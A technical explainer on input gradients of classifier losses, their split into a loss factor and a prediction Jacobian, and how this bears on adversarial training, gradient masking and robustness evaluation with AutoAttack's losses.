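# Input gradients of neural network losses: their two factors and their role in adversarial training

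## How the input gradient splits into a loss factor and a prediction Jacobian

The input gradient of a neural network is the derivative of its loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. Training instead uses the derivative with respect to the weights to reduce the loss. Extending the same backward pass to the input gives one number per pixel, which measures how fast the loss would change if that pixel changed. Attackers use these numbers to find small input changes that make a classifier fail. Defenders try to train classifiers for which no such changes exist, and many of their methods work by making the input gradient small.

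By the chain rule, the input gradient is the product of the loss factor, which describes how the loss changes with the network's outputs, and the prediction Jacobian, which describes how those outputs change with the input. The gradient can be small because either factor is small. A small Jacobian means that the outputs barely change near that input, so the classifier is robust there. But the outputs can still change a lot if only the loss factor is small, and the classifier may then be as fragile as it was with a larger gradient.

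### Attacks, adversarial training and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For an input x that the classifier gets right, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) calls x + δ adversarial if the perturbation δ has norm at most ε and the top-scoring class is no longer the true one. An L-infinity bound limits the change in each pixel to ε, while an L2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε.

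The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) looks for such a perturbation in a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it: compute the input gradient, keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of ε = 0.25 gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each new point and pulls the point back inside the bound whenever it strays. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.)

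Adversarial training fits the weights to perturbed inputs. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, write its objective as a min-max problem over the weights θ and the perturbation δ:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Solving the inner maximum exactly at every training step would take too much computation, so adversarial training approximates it with FGSM or PGD and updates the weights on the result. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version that averaged the loss on clean inputs with the loss on FGSM inputs, and the error rate of one kind of MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The min-max form was still the usual one in August 2026, when *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026) proposed dropping the inner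 search and computing perturbations from the weights through a linearisation. The paper reports that the resulting models perform comparably to those from 40-step PGD training only for relative L2 budgets up to 0.012.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and bound. It can only overestimate the model's robustness, since a better attack might find examples that the first one missed. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained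 Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 94.5% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 0% under the first two AutoAttack attacks. After adversarial training, the figures were 74.0% and 41.5%.

Gradient masking occurs when gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation bound. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, analyse a well-known case, a training method called defensive distillation. It makes the loss gradient too small for FGSM to use, but a simple attack that aims for a chosen wrong class still succeeds.

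### The chain rule and the common loss factors

Write z for the logits, the raw class scores that the network computes from x. A small change δ in the input changes the logits by Jδ, where the prediction Jacobian J has one row per class and one column per input entry, and row k is the input gradient of logit k. A small change Δz in the logits changes the loss by rᵀΔz, where r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Put Jδ in place of Δz and the loss changes by rᵀJδ. The vector that multiplies δ is the input gradient:

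∇ₓL = Jᵀr = Σ_k r_k ∇z_k

J depends on the weights and the input, but not on the label or the loss. The loss factor r depends on the label and the loss, and on the network only through the logits. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) splits each PGD step this way, and *DRIFT* (2025) calls r the "logit-space factor". Backpropagation computes the product Jᵀr directly, so software never has to build the whole matrix J, which would be impractical for large images.

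Most of the literature uses one of three losses. In the table, y is the one-hot label vector, with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. As a subscript, y is the index of the true class.

| Loss | Formula | Loss factor r | Sum of the entries of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | ½‖z − y‖² | z − y | any value |
| Softmax cross-entropy | −log p_y | p − y | 0 |
| Logit margin loss | largest z_k with k ≠ y, minus z_y | −1 at the true class, +1 at its strongest rival, 0 elsewhere | 0 |

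Differentiating the square gives the squared-loss entry. *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019) omits the factor of 1/2 from the loss, which doubles r. For cross-entropy, the softmax turns logits into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so the loss equals −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is p_k, and the term −z_y contributes −1 at the true class. So r = p − y for any architecture, as Katzir and Elovici stress. The margin loss comes from an attack by Carlini and Wagner and is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

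These factors behave differently as a classifier improves. With squared loss, r grows in proportion to the error and has no upper limit. With cross-entropy, the absolute values of r's entries add up to 2(1 − p_y), which is at most 2 and shrinks toward zero as the classifier grows confident in the true class. With the margin loss, r has the same length at every level of confidence. For a Kullback–Leibler loss between the predictions on a clean and a perturbed input, r is the difference between the two probability vectors, which has the same form as the cross-entropy factor.

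The zero in the last column of the table has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Suppose someone adds the same function a(x) to every logit. The probabilities do not change, so neither does r. Every row of J gains the vector ∇a, and the input gradient therefore gains ∇a times the sum of the entries of r, which is zero. A network could have enormous logit gradients, and as long as they all agreed its input gradient would vanish. Writing r_y as minus the sum of the other entries makes the point explicit for cross-entropy:

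∇ₓL = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y)

The input gradient depends on J only through differences between its rows. The norm of the difference between two classes' rows is called their gradient gap, just as the difference between their logits is called their logit gap. The weights p_k in the sum add up to 1 − p_y, so the norm of the input gradient is at most (1 − p_y) times the largest gradient gap between the true class and any other. This bound is small when the confidence p_y is high or the gradient gaps are small.

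Croce and Hein point out that cross-entropy is invariant to shifts of the logits but not to rescaling. Multiplying all logits by 10 leaves every decision unchanged and makes the Jacobian J ten times larger. On a correctly classified input, however, the loss factor r shrinks much faster than J grows once the classifier is confident.

### A worked example

Take a linear classifier z = Wx with two inputs and three classes, where the rows of W are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Let x = (1, 0.5) and let class 1 be the true class. Since the model is linear, the Jacobian J is W.

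The logits are (2, 0.5, −1.5), and the softmax gives p ≈ (0.798, 0.178, 0.024). The loss factor is p − y ≈ (−0.202, 0.178, 0.024), and its entries sum to zero as they should. Weighting the rows of W by these numbers gives

∇ₓL ≈ −0.202 · (2, 0) + 0.178 · (0, 1) + 0.024 · (−1, −1) ≈ (−0.428, 0.154)

with an L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of 0.582. Raising the first input lowers the loss and raising the second increases it. The formula with row differences gives the same vector: 0.178 · (−2, 1) + 0.024 · (−3, −1). Adding (10, 10) to every row of W would raise each logit by 15 and leave the gradient where it is.

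At the same point, the margin loss has gradient (−2, 1), because class 2 is the strongest rival. Its L1 norm is 3, about five times larger, even though the Jacobian is the same. The two gradients have the same signs, so FGSM takes the same step with either loss. You can therefore learn little about the model from the size of an input gradient alone.

### Length, singular values and alignment

The L2 norm makes it possible to say precisely what the size of Jᵀr depends on. The singular value decomposition writes J as a set of paired directions: J stretches an input direction v_i by a factor σ_i, the singular value, and turns it into a logit direction u_i. In these terms

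‖Jᵀr‖₂² = Σ_i σ_i² (u_iᵀr)²

The gradient is long if r is long, the singular values of J are large, and r points along the logit directions with large singular values. Because of shift invariance, it makes sense to subtract the average row from every row of J before computing the singular values. In the example, they are then about 2.24 and 1.29. The loss factor has length 0.270 and the gradient has length 0.455, which is 1.68 times as long. A zero-sum loss factor of the same length but a different direction could have produced a gradient as short as 0.35 or as long as 0.60.

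In real networks, attacks find the directions with large singular values. Roth and colleagues computed the full spectrum at 200 CIFAR-10 test images and at their perturbed versions, using the Jacobian of the last hidden layer of a seven-layer convolutional network. Adversarial training had reduced the singular values considerably. PGD perturbations aligned strongly with the leading input directions v_i and progressively less with lower-ranked ones. Roth and colleagues explain this alignment by noting that each PGD step resembles one round of the power method, the standard iterative way to find a matrix's largest singular value. A single gradient is only one round, and is in general a poor approximation to the leading direction.

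Adversarial training also changes r. Seguin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have smaller top logits and smaller logit gaps than ordinary ones. Smaller gaps mean lower confidence, which should make r, the cross-entropy loss factor, larger on correctly classified inputs. If so, the robustness of these networks comes from the Jacobian, despite the larger r. With gradient masking, by contrast, the loss factor is tiny and the Jacobian is not reduced.

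### The first-order rise in the loss

For a small perturbation the loss rises by about gᵀδ, where g is the input gradient. An attacker with budget ε wants the δ that makes this product largest. Under an L-infinity bound the choice is easy: each entry of δ can be ε or −ε independently of the rest, so it takes the sign of the matching entry of g, and the products add up to ε times the L1 norm of g. That is the FGSM step. Under an L2 bound the best δ points along g and the rise is ε times the L2 norm. The general rule is

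max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of gᵀδ = ε‖g‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) proves it in a few lines for any p.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the same result as a lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and observe that the dual norm separates adversarial noise from random noise. The effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel, whereas adversarial changes all push the loss the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues had made a related calculation for a single linear unit with n weights of average magnitude m, showing that an L-infinity perturbation of size ε can shift its output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

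In the worked example, an L-infinity bound of 0.1 gives a predicted loss increase of 0.1 × 0.582 ≈ 0.058. The FGSM step moves x to (0.9, 0.6) and changes the logits to (1.8, 0.6, −1.5). The loss rises from 0.226 to 0.291, an increase of about 0.065, which is an eighth more than predicted. The classifier is still correct because its logit gap to class 2 has only narrowed from 1.5 to 1.2. The gradient of that gap has an L1 norm of 3, so an attacker would need ε = 0.5 to close it.

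Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support the linear estimate on actual networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and PGD, at many strengths. When they plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm, all the networks fell almost on a single curve, regardless of training method. This is good evidence that the first-order term dominates, but only for small perturbations, because the attacks could change a pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, compared with 3.1% in a CIFAR-10 test by Croce and Hein. The curve also can't be a general law because, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note, rescaling a network's weights changes the cross-entropy, and therefore the adversarial damage to the loss, without changing any decision.

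### Curvature and the input Hessian

The gap between 0.058 and 0.065 comes from curvature, which the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input (the input Hessian) describes. Differentiating Jᵀr once more by the product rule gives, for cross-entropy,

H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + Σ_k r_k ∇²z_k

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The part with diag(p) − ppᵀ records how the loss factor changes as the logits move. The sum over ∇²z_k records how the Jacobian itself changes.

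In a ReLU network that sum is zero almost everywhere. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so as long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are a linear function of the network's input plus a constant, and their second derivatives are zero. The inputs at which some unit switches form a set of measure zero. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses this to write the input Hessian in closed form, with only the diag(p) − ppᵀ part left. In networks with smooth activations, both parts remain.

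For a perturbation δ with logit changes u = Jδ, the surviving part makes δᵀHδ the variance of the entries of u when class k has probability p_k. In the example, u = (−0.2, 0.1, 0) and the variance is about 0.0136. The second-order correction is half of that, 0.0068, which brings the predicted loss increase to 0.0650, compared with an actual increase of 0.0654. As x moves towards (0.9, 0.6), the probability of class 1 falls from 0.798 to 0.747, the loss factor grows, and the L1 norm of the gradient rises from 0.582 to 0.731. The linear estimate uses only the starting value of 0.582. The Jacobian is constant in this model, so all the curvature comes from r.

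*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) derives the two-class version for logistic regression with weights w and an L2 bound η. The loss rises by η|p − y|‖w‖₂ plus ½η²p(1 − p)‖w‖₂² (the printed formula lacks the final square). In both terms, one factor again depends on confidence and another on the weights. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) shows that the eigenvalues of the softmax factor, diag(p) − ppᵀ, lie between 0 and the largest value of 2p_k(1 − p_k), which is at most one half. Within a linear region, the loss can therefore curve sharply only if the Jacobian is large.

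Since none of these eigenvalues is negative, the loss is convex wherever the network is linear, and the first-order estimate is a lower bound there. Yao and colleagues go further and call the attacker's problem "saddle-free" almost everywhere, but the exceptions matter. The function −|x|, for example, has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its peak. A perturbation of realistic size can cross many switching points, and J jumps at each, so the loss may not be convex across regions even though it is convex within each one. Roth and colleagues also found that the largest singular value grew with distance from a data point in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, while adversarially trained networks stayed nearly linear throughout the bound used in training. This property is called local linearity, meaning that the gradient stays nearly constant within the bound.

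The linear estimate fails badly for one of the CIFAR-10 networks reported by Yao and colleagues. The network was trained to a training loss of about 0.001 and classified every training image correctly. Its input gradient had a norm of 0.05 on the training data and 20.41 on the test data. If 0.05 is the average L2 norm per image, the average L1 norm is at most √3072 ≈ 55 times larger, so by the linear estimate an FGSM step of 0.02 should raise the average loss by at most about 0.055. But the step cut accuracy on the training images from 100% to 48%, and each misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. The gradient was small because p_y is close to 1 on nearly every image at so low a training loss, which makes the loss factor tiny.

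## Linear regression, where the effect of both factors can be computed exactly

A linear regression model predicts a number xᵀβ from an input x, where β is a vector of weights. Its prediction Jacobian is the single row βᵀ, which is the same at every input. Because the Jacobian is constant, one can solve the attacker's problem exactly and check how much of the solution the input gradient captures. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) starts from this exact solution and compares adversarial training with older ways of keeping weights small.

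### The worst-case squared error

Let e = y − xᵀβ be the residual, the amount by which the prediction misses the target. A perturbation δ changes the residual to e − δᵀβ. Under the bound ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the product δᵀβ can take any value between −ε‖β‖* and ε‖β‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual norm. The attacker picks the sign that pushes the residual away from zero, which gives

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (e − δᵀβ)² = (|e| + ε‖β‖*)² = e² + 2ε|e|‖β‖* + ε²‖β‖*²

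The loss here is e², without the factor of ½, so the loss factor has size 2|e| and the input gradient has dual norm 2|e|‖β‖*. The term 2ε|e|‖β‖* is ε times this norm, which is the first-order rise in the loss, and it contains both factors. The term ε²‖β‖*² comes from the curvature of the squared loss and contains only the Jacobian. There are no higher-order terms because the third derivative of a square is zero.

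With a residual of 0.1, a norm ‖β‖* of 3 and ε = 0.2, the clean loss is 0.01 and the first-order term adds 0.12, for an estimate of 0.13. The exact worst-case loss is (0.1 + 0.6)² = 0.49. If the model fitted the point perfectly, the residual, the input gradient and the first-order estimate would all be zero, but the attacker could still raise the loss to 0.36.

There are two ways to halve the input gradient in this example:

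| Model | Residual | ‖β‖* | Gradient norm | First-order estimate | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Half the residual | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.0625 | 0.4225 |
| Half the norm | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Halving the Jacobian removes two-thirds of the adversarial loss, while halving the loss factor barely reduces it. The first-order estimate wrongly predicts that halving the loss factor would reduce it more.

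### Small radii and the interpolation threshold

With more weights than training examples, there are usually many weight vectors that fit the training data exactly, called interpolators. Every interpolator has a zero input gradient at every training point, so the clean loss plus ε times the gradient norm is zero for all of them and doesn't favor any one. Penalties on the gradient norm in deep networks have the same limitation. The exact adversarial loss of an interpolator is ε²‖β‖*², which is smallest for the interpolator with the smallest dual norm.

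Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this minimum-norm interpolator beats all other weight vectors too, including those that do not fit the data, exactly when the radius ε is no larger than

ε̄ = 1 / (n · max_i |α_i|)

Here n is the number of training examples and α_i is the rate at which the smallest achievable norm changes with target i. The vector α solves the convex problem of maximising αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, where the rows of X are the training inputs.

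To see where the threshold comes from, suppose the model fits example i with a small residual t instead of exactly. The average absolute residual rises by t/n, and the norm can fall by |α_i|t. To first order in t, the adversarial loss changes by 2ε‖β‖*(t/n − ε|α_i|t). This lowers the loss only if ε|α_i| is greater than 1/n, so as ε grows, the first example to lose its exact fit is the one where a small residual reduces the norm the most.

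A single training example shows how abrupt the switch is. Suppose the target is 1 and x has L2 length 1. The best β is a multiple a of x, and the square root of the adversarial loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. Between a = 0 and a = 1 this is a straight line with slope ε − 1, so the minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, when ε is below 1, and at a = 0 when ε is above 1. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖β‖₂² to the squared error, gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches 1 smoothly as λ shrinks but never reaches it. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same contrast in simulated data with 60 examples and 200 features. As they weakened the penalty, the training error of ridge regression fell gradually, whereas that of adversarial training dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted threshold.

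At test time, an attack of radius ε raises the root-mean-square error of any linear model by at most ε‖β‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The minimum-norm interpolator keeps this bound low only for the attack whose dual norm it minimises. For example, the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm can have an L1 norm up to √p times its L2 norm, where p is the number of features, and the L1 norm determines the bound for an L∞ attack.

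### Larger radii, Lasso and ridge

At the other extreme, β = 0 is optimal if and only if ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁. The Jacobian is then zero, so attacks have no effect, but the model predicts zero for every input.

Between the two thresholds, adversarial training behaves much like a penalty on the weights. Under an L∞ bound, the dual norm is the L1 norm, and adversarial training closely resembles Lasso, which adds λ‖β‖₁ to the squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. Under an L2 bound, it closely resembles ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As the penalty changed, the weights from L∞ adversarial training and Lasso followed almost the same path.

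The resemblance is easiest to derive when the inputs have mean zero and every target is positive and larger than its prediction. The average absolute residual then equals the average target, whatever β is. The first-order term, averaged over the data, is therefore a constant times ε‖β‖*, which penalizes only the Jacobian.

In general the residuals do depend on β, and the strength of the penalty changes during training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses stochastic gradient descent on Gaussian inputs under an L2 bound. Up to constant factors, the adversarial loss evolves as it would under ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both adapt during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. Convergence is harder to guarantee than in ordinary noiseless least squares,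 where a suitable constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum. Sabelli shows that no constant rate does this for the adversarial version.

Because the first-order term depends on the residuals, ε can be set without knowing how large the noise is. Suppose the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus a noise vector ξ. The standard error bound for Lasso needs λ to exceed 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/n, so setting λ requires knowing roughly how large the noise is. For L∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar bound when ε exceeds 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so this threshold stays the same. Near the true weights the residuals are roughly the noise, so when the data are noisier, the loss factor is larger and the first-order term penalises ‖β‖₁ more heavily. With Gaussian noise, an ε proportional to √(log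 p / n) is enough.

This advice is for predicting well on clean data, and the recommended radius shrinks as the dataset grows. A defender who expects attacks of a fixed size has no reason to shrink the radius.

### Kernel regression with perturbed features

Kernel methods extend the closed form to functions that are not linear in the input. They map x to a vector of features φ(x), possibly infinitely many, and fit a function f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ that is linear in those features. Finding the worst perturbation of x is generally intractable because φ is nonlinear. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb φ(x) instead, by a vector of norm at most ε. The worst case is then

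(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the norm of f in the feature space. This loss is an upper bound on the damage from any change to x that moves φ(x) by at most ε. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²), for example, a feature radius of 0.1 covers every input change of L2 length up to about 0.07. The bound can be loose, since most feature vectors within the radius do not correspond to any actual input.

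The method minimises the loss by alternating between solving a weighted kernel ridge regression and updating the weights. At the solution, the ridge penalty equals ε² plus ε times the average absolute residual divided by ‖f‖, so it grows with the noise, as in the linear case. An example with residual e has weight 1 + ε‖f‖/|e|. Examples that the model fits closely therefore get very large weights, which is why the model can fit them exactly. A radius proportional to 1/√n again works without knowledge of the noise level.

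The kernel paper also tests robustness on Abalone, a standard regression dataset, and reports R², the share of the variation in the targets that a model explains. A negative R² is worse than predicting the average. Kernel ridge regression scored 0.57 on clean inputs and −0.16 under an L∞ attack of size 0.1. Adversarial training in feature space with a radius of 0.1 raised the score under attack to 0.30 but lowered the clean score to 0.38. Adversarial training on the inputs reached only −0.11 under the same attack. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise. The comparison is hard to judge because the paper gives the radius for training on the inputs as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.

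### Logistic loss and the fading penalty

For binary classification with labels y = ±1, logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(wᵀx + b) is the margin. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the attacker wants to make m as small as possible, and the most that a perturbation can subtract is ε‖w‖*. The worst case is

log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖*)))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for the L∞ bound, where a single FGSM step finds the worst perturbation exactly.

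The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the norm is inside the logarithm. The derivative of the adversarial loss with respect to ‖w‖* is ε(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class at the perturbed input. If ε‖w‖* = 1, this derivative is 0.27ε at a margin of 2 and 0.007ε at a margin of 6. For weight decay, the derivative with respect to ‖w‖₁ is λ at either margin. Goodfellow and colleagues considered the decrease an advantage, since weight decay keeps shrinking the weights of a model that already has a good margin.

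Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, object that the penalty fades only for predictions that are both confident and correct, which a large ε can rule out. The margin is ‖w‖₂d, where d is the signed distance from the input to the decision boundary, and an L2 perturbation of size ε can reduce it to ‖w‖₂(d − ε). Larger weights therefore drive the adversarial loss toward zero if d is greater than ε, but if d is less than ε they increase the loss and the penalty never fades.

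In their experiments on telling threes from sevens in MNIST, the penalty stayed active with ε = 0.25 in the L∞ norm. Training with FGSM failed at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 0.25 the trained model still reached about 96% accuracy on clean images and 71% under FGSM. Under the same attack, a model with L2 weight decay had 41% accuracy and an undefended model had 1%. However, the model with weight decay was more robust than the FGSM-trained model when Galloway and colleagues changed a few pixels by a large amount.

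Suppose some linear classifier keeps every training point further than ε from the boundary. Feng and Paudice (2026) prove in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that, under an L∞ bound, gradient descent then drives the adversarial loss to zero while the weights w grow without limit. The direction of w converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin. The Jacobian of this robust classifier grows with the weights, so the robustness cannot come from a small Jacobian. Its robustness depends on the margin divided by ‖w‖*, which is the distance to the boundary in the attacker's norm.

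Convergence can be extremely slow. For any number of training steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after that many steps, whatever the step size. These datasets have one informative feature and a huge number of features smaller than ε. The L1 norm makes the weights of the small features flip back and forth around zero, and their combined effect outweighs the progress on the informative feature.

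The penalty can remain large even when the model is confident on the clean input. With a margin of 6 and ε‖w‖* = 8, the clean loss is 0.0025 and the first-order estimate of the adversarial loss is 0.022. Adding the curvature term made the estimate exact in linear regression, but here it raises the estimate only to 0.10, because the curvature is also tiny when the model is confident. The true worst-case loss is 2.13, and the classifier gets the perturbed input wrong.

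### From a constant Jacobian to deep networks

The warning about fitted points also applies to deep networks. For a ReLU network with a single output f and squared loss, the worst-case loss is still (|e| + ε‖∇f‖*)² as long as the perturbation stays inside one linear region. Squared loss also still penalizes the Jacobian at fitted points, while the penalty from cross-entropy fades once the network is confident on the perturbed inputs.

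The exact thresholds, the convexity of the training problem, the exactness of a single FGSM step and the close link with weight decay all depend on the model being linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that L1 weight decay overestimates the attacker's power in networks with several outputs or layers, because one perturbation usually cannot line up with all the weight vectors at once. On MNIST, they trained a network successfully with FGSM at ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on its first layer left the training error above 5%. Galloway and colleagues reply that this is a single result from a network whose architecture the original paper does not describe.

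A linear model also has only one β for all its inputs. Reducing the norm of β lowers the model's sensitivity everywhere but usually worsens the fit somewhat. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network can be almost constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs, so it can become robust in a way that a linear model cannot. But its outputs can also be flat only at the training points and steep a short distance away.

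## Overconfident classifiers whose input gradients vanish

The cross-entropy loss of a correctly classified image is never exactly zero, so training can keep lowering it by making the logits larger. Deep networks that fit their training images well therefore tend to become very confident about them. This confidence shrinks the loss factor p − y and therefore the input gradient, but it need not shrink the Jacobian. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights also contains p − y, so an image that the network classifies confidently has almost no further influence on training, and the logits around it stay as steep as they were.

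To see how fast the gradient vanishes, multiply all the logits by a constant α. Let m be the original logit gap between the true class y and its strongest rival k. Once the classifier is confident and the other classes are far behind, 1 − p_y is about e^(−αm), which gives

‖∇ₓL‖ ≈ α · e^(−αm) · ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖

where the last factor is the gradient gap before the rescaling. The factor α comes from the Jacobian and e^(−αm) from the loss factor. For large α, the exponential wins easily.

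### The worked example with larger logits

Take the linear classifier from the first section and multiply its weights by 10. At x = (1, 0.5) the logits become (20, 5, −15). Class 1 still wins, and every other input keeps its class too. But the probability of class 2 drops from 0.178 to about 3.06 × 10⁻⁷, and that of class 3 is negligible. The input gradient is now

∇ₓL ≈ 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ · (−20, 10) ≈ (−0.0000061, 0.0000031)

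and its L1 norm has fallen from 0.582 to about 0.000009. The Jacobian is ten times larger, but the loss factor is about 660,000 times smaller.

The rescaled classifier is exactly as easy to fool as the original. An L∞ perturbation of 0.5 gives classes 1 and 2 equal scores in both classifiers. The linear estimate of the resulting rise in the rescaled classifier's loss is 0.0000046, but the actual rise is 0.693, about 150,000 times as much.

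The gradient's two entries have the same signs as before, so in exact arithmetic FGSM takes the same step against either classifier. A vanishing gradient stops FGSM only because computers round its entries to zero.

### What 32-bit rounding adds

Neural network software typically stores numbers in 32 bits, which makes them about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just below 1. Once the logit gap exceeds about 17, the computed p_y therefore rounds to exactly 1, and the true class's entry in p − y is exactly 0. But the smallest positive 32-bit number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a rival class's entry stays nonzero until its logit is about 104 below that of the true class.

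Between these two limits, the entries of the computed loss factor no longer sum to zero, and the gradient can point in the wrong direction. For instance, multiplying the original logits in the example by 30 makes the gaps 45 and 105. The entries for classes 1 and 3 then round to zero, leaving only the entry for class 2, about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The computed gradient is a multiple of (0, 1), although the exact gradient is a multiple of (−2, 1).

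Taking the sign gives the second input its full step, however tiny its gradient was, but gives the first input no step because the sign of zero is zero. FGSM now needs ε = 1.5 instead of 0.5 to reach the decision boundary. If the logits are 100 times larger than the originals, every gradient entry rounds to zero and FGSM returns the image unchanged. Dividing the gradient by its length, as L2 attacks do, has the same limitation.

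### Dividing a real network's logits

Croce and Hein showed this effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, under an L∞ bound of 0.031. This rescaling doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, so all four versions are equally robust. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero on correctly classified test images, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored the gradients and lowered the measured robust accuracy.

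Their larger evaluation of the same model indicates how misleading the zeros were. The model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, left 79.67% when it used cross-entropy and 41.16% when it used a loss that does not saturate. The gradient-free Square Attack left 47.99%. When an attack without gradients does so much better than one with gradients, the gradients are probably at fault. (The paper that introduced the model had reported 43.17%, so its own evaluation had largely avoided the problem.)

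### The margin loss and the difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Rescaling works if the attacker finds a suitable constant. The alternative is to leave the logits alone and attack a loss whose factor does not vanish, such as the margin loss (the strongest rival's logit minus the true class's). Evaluation papers often call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Adding a constant to all logits leaves this loss unchanged, but multiplying them by 10 makes both the loss and its gradient ten times larger. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient too, and they propose the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to rule that out:

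DLR = −(z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves each difference unchanged, and multiplying every logit by the same positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

In the worked example, the DLR loss is −1.5/3.5 ≈ −0.43 at any scale of the logits. Its loss factor is about (−0.163, 0.286, −0.122) for the original logits. If the logits grow tenfold, each entry shrinks tenfold, which exactly offsets the larger Jacobian.

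| Loss | Unchanged by a common shift of the logits | Unchanged by a common rescaling | L1 norm of the gradient, original logits | L1 norm, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | yes | no | 0.582 | 0.000009 |
| CW | yes | no | 3 | 30 |
| DLR | yes | yes | 0.61 | 0.61 |

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which replaces the largest incorrect-class logit in the numerator with the logit of a chosen class t. It also replaces z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without the second change, an attack targeting the third-ranked class would have a constant loss of −1 in the neighbourhood of the input, so its gradient would be zero.

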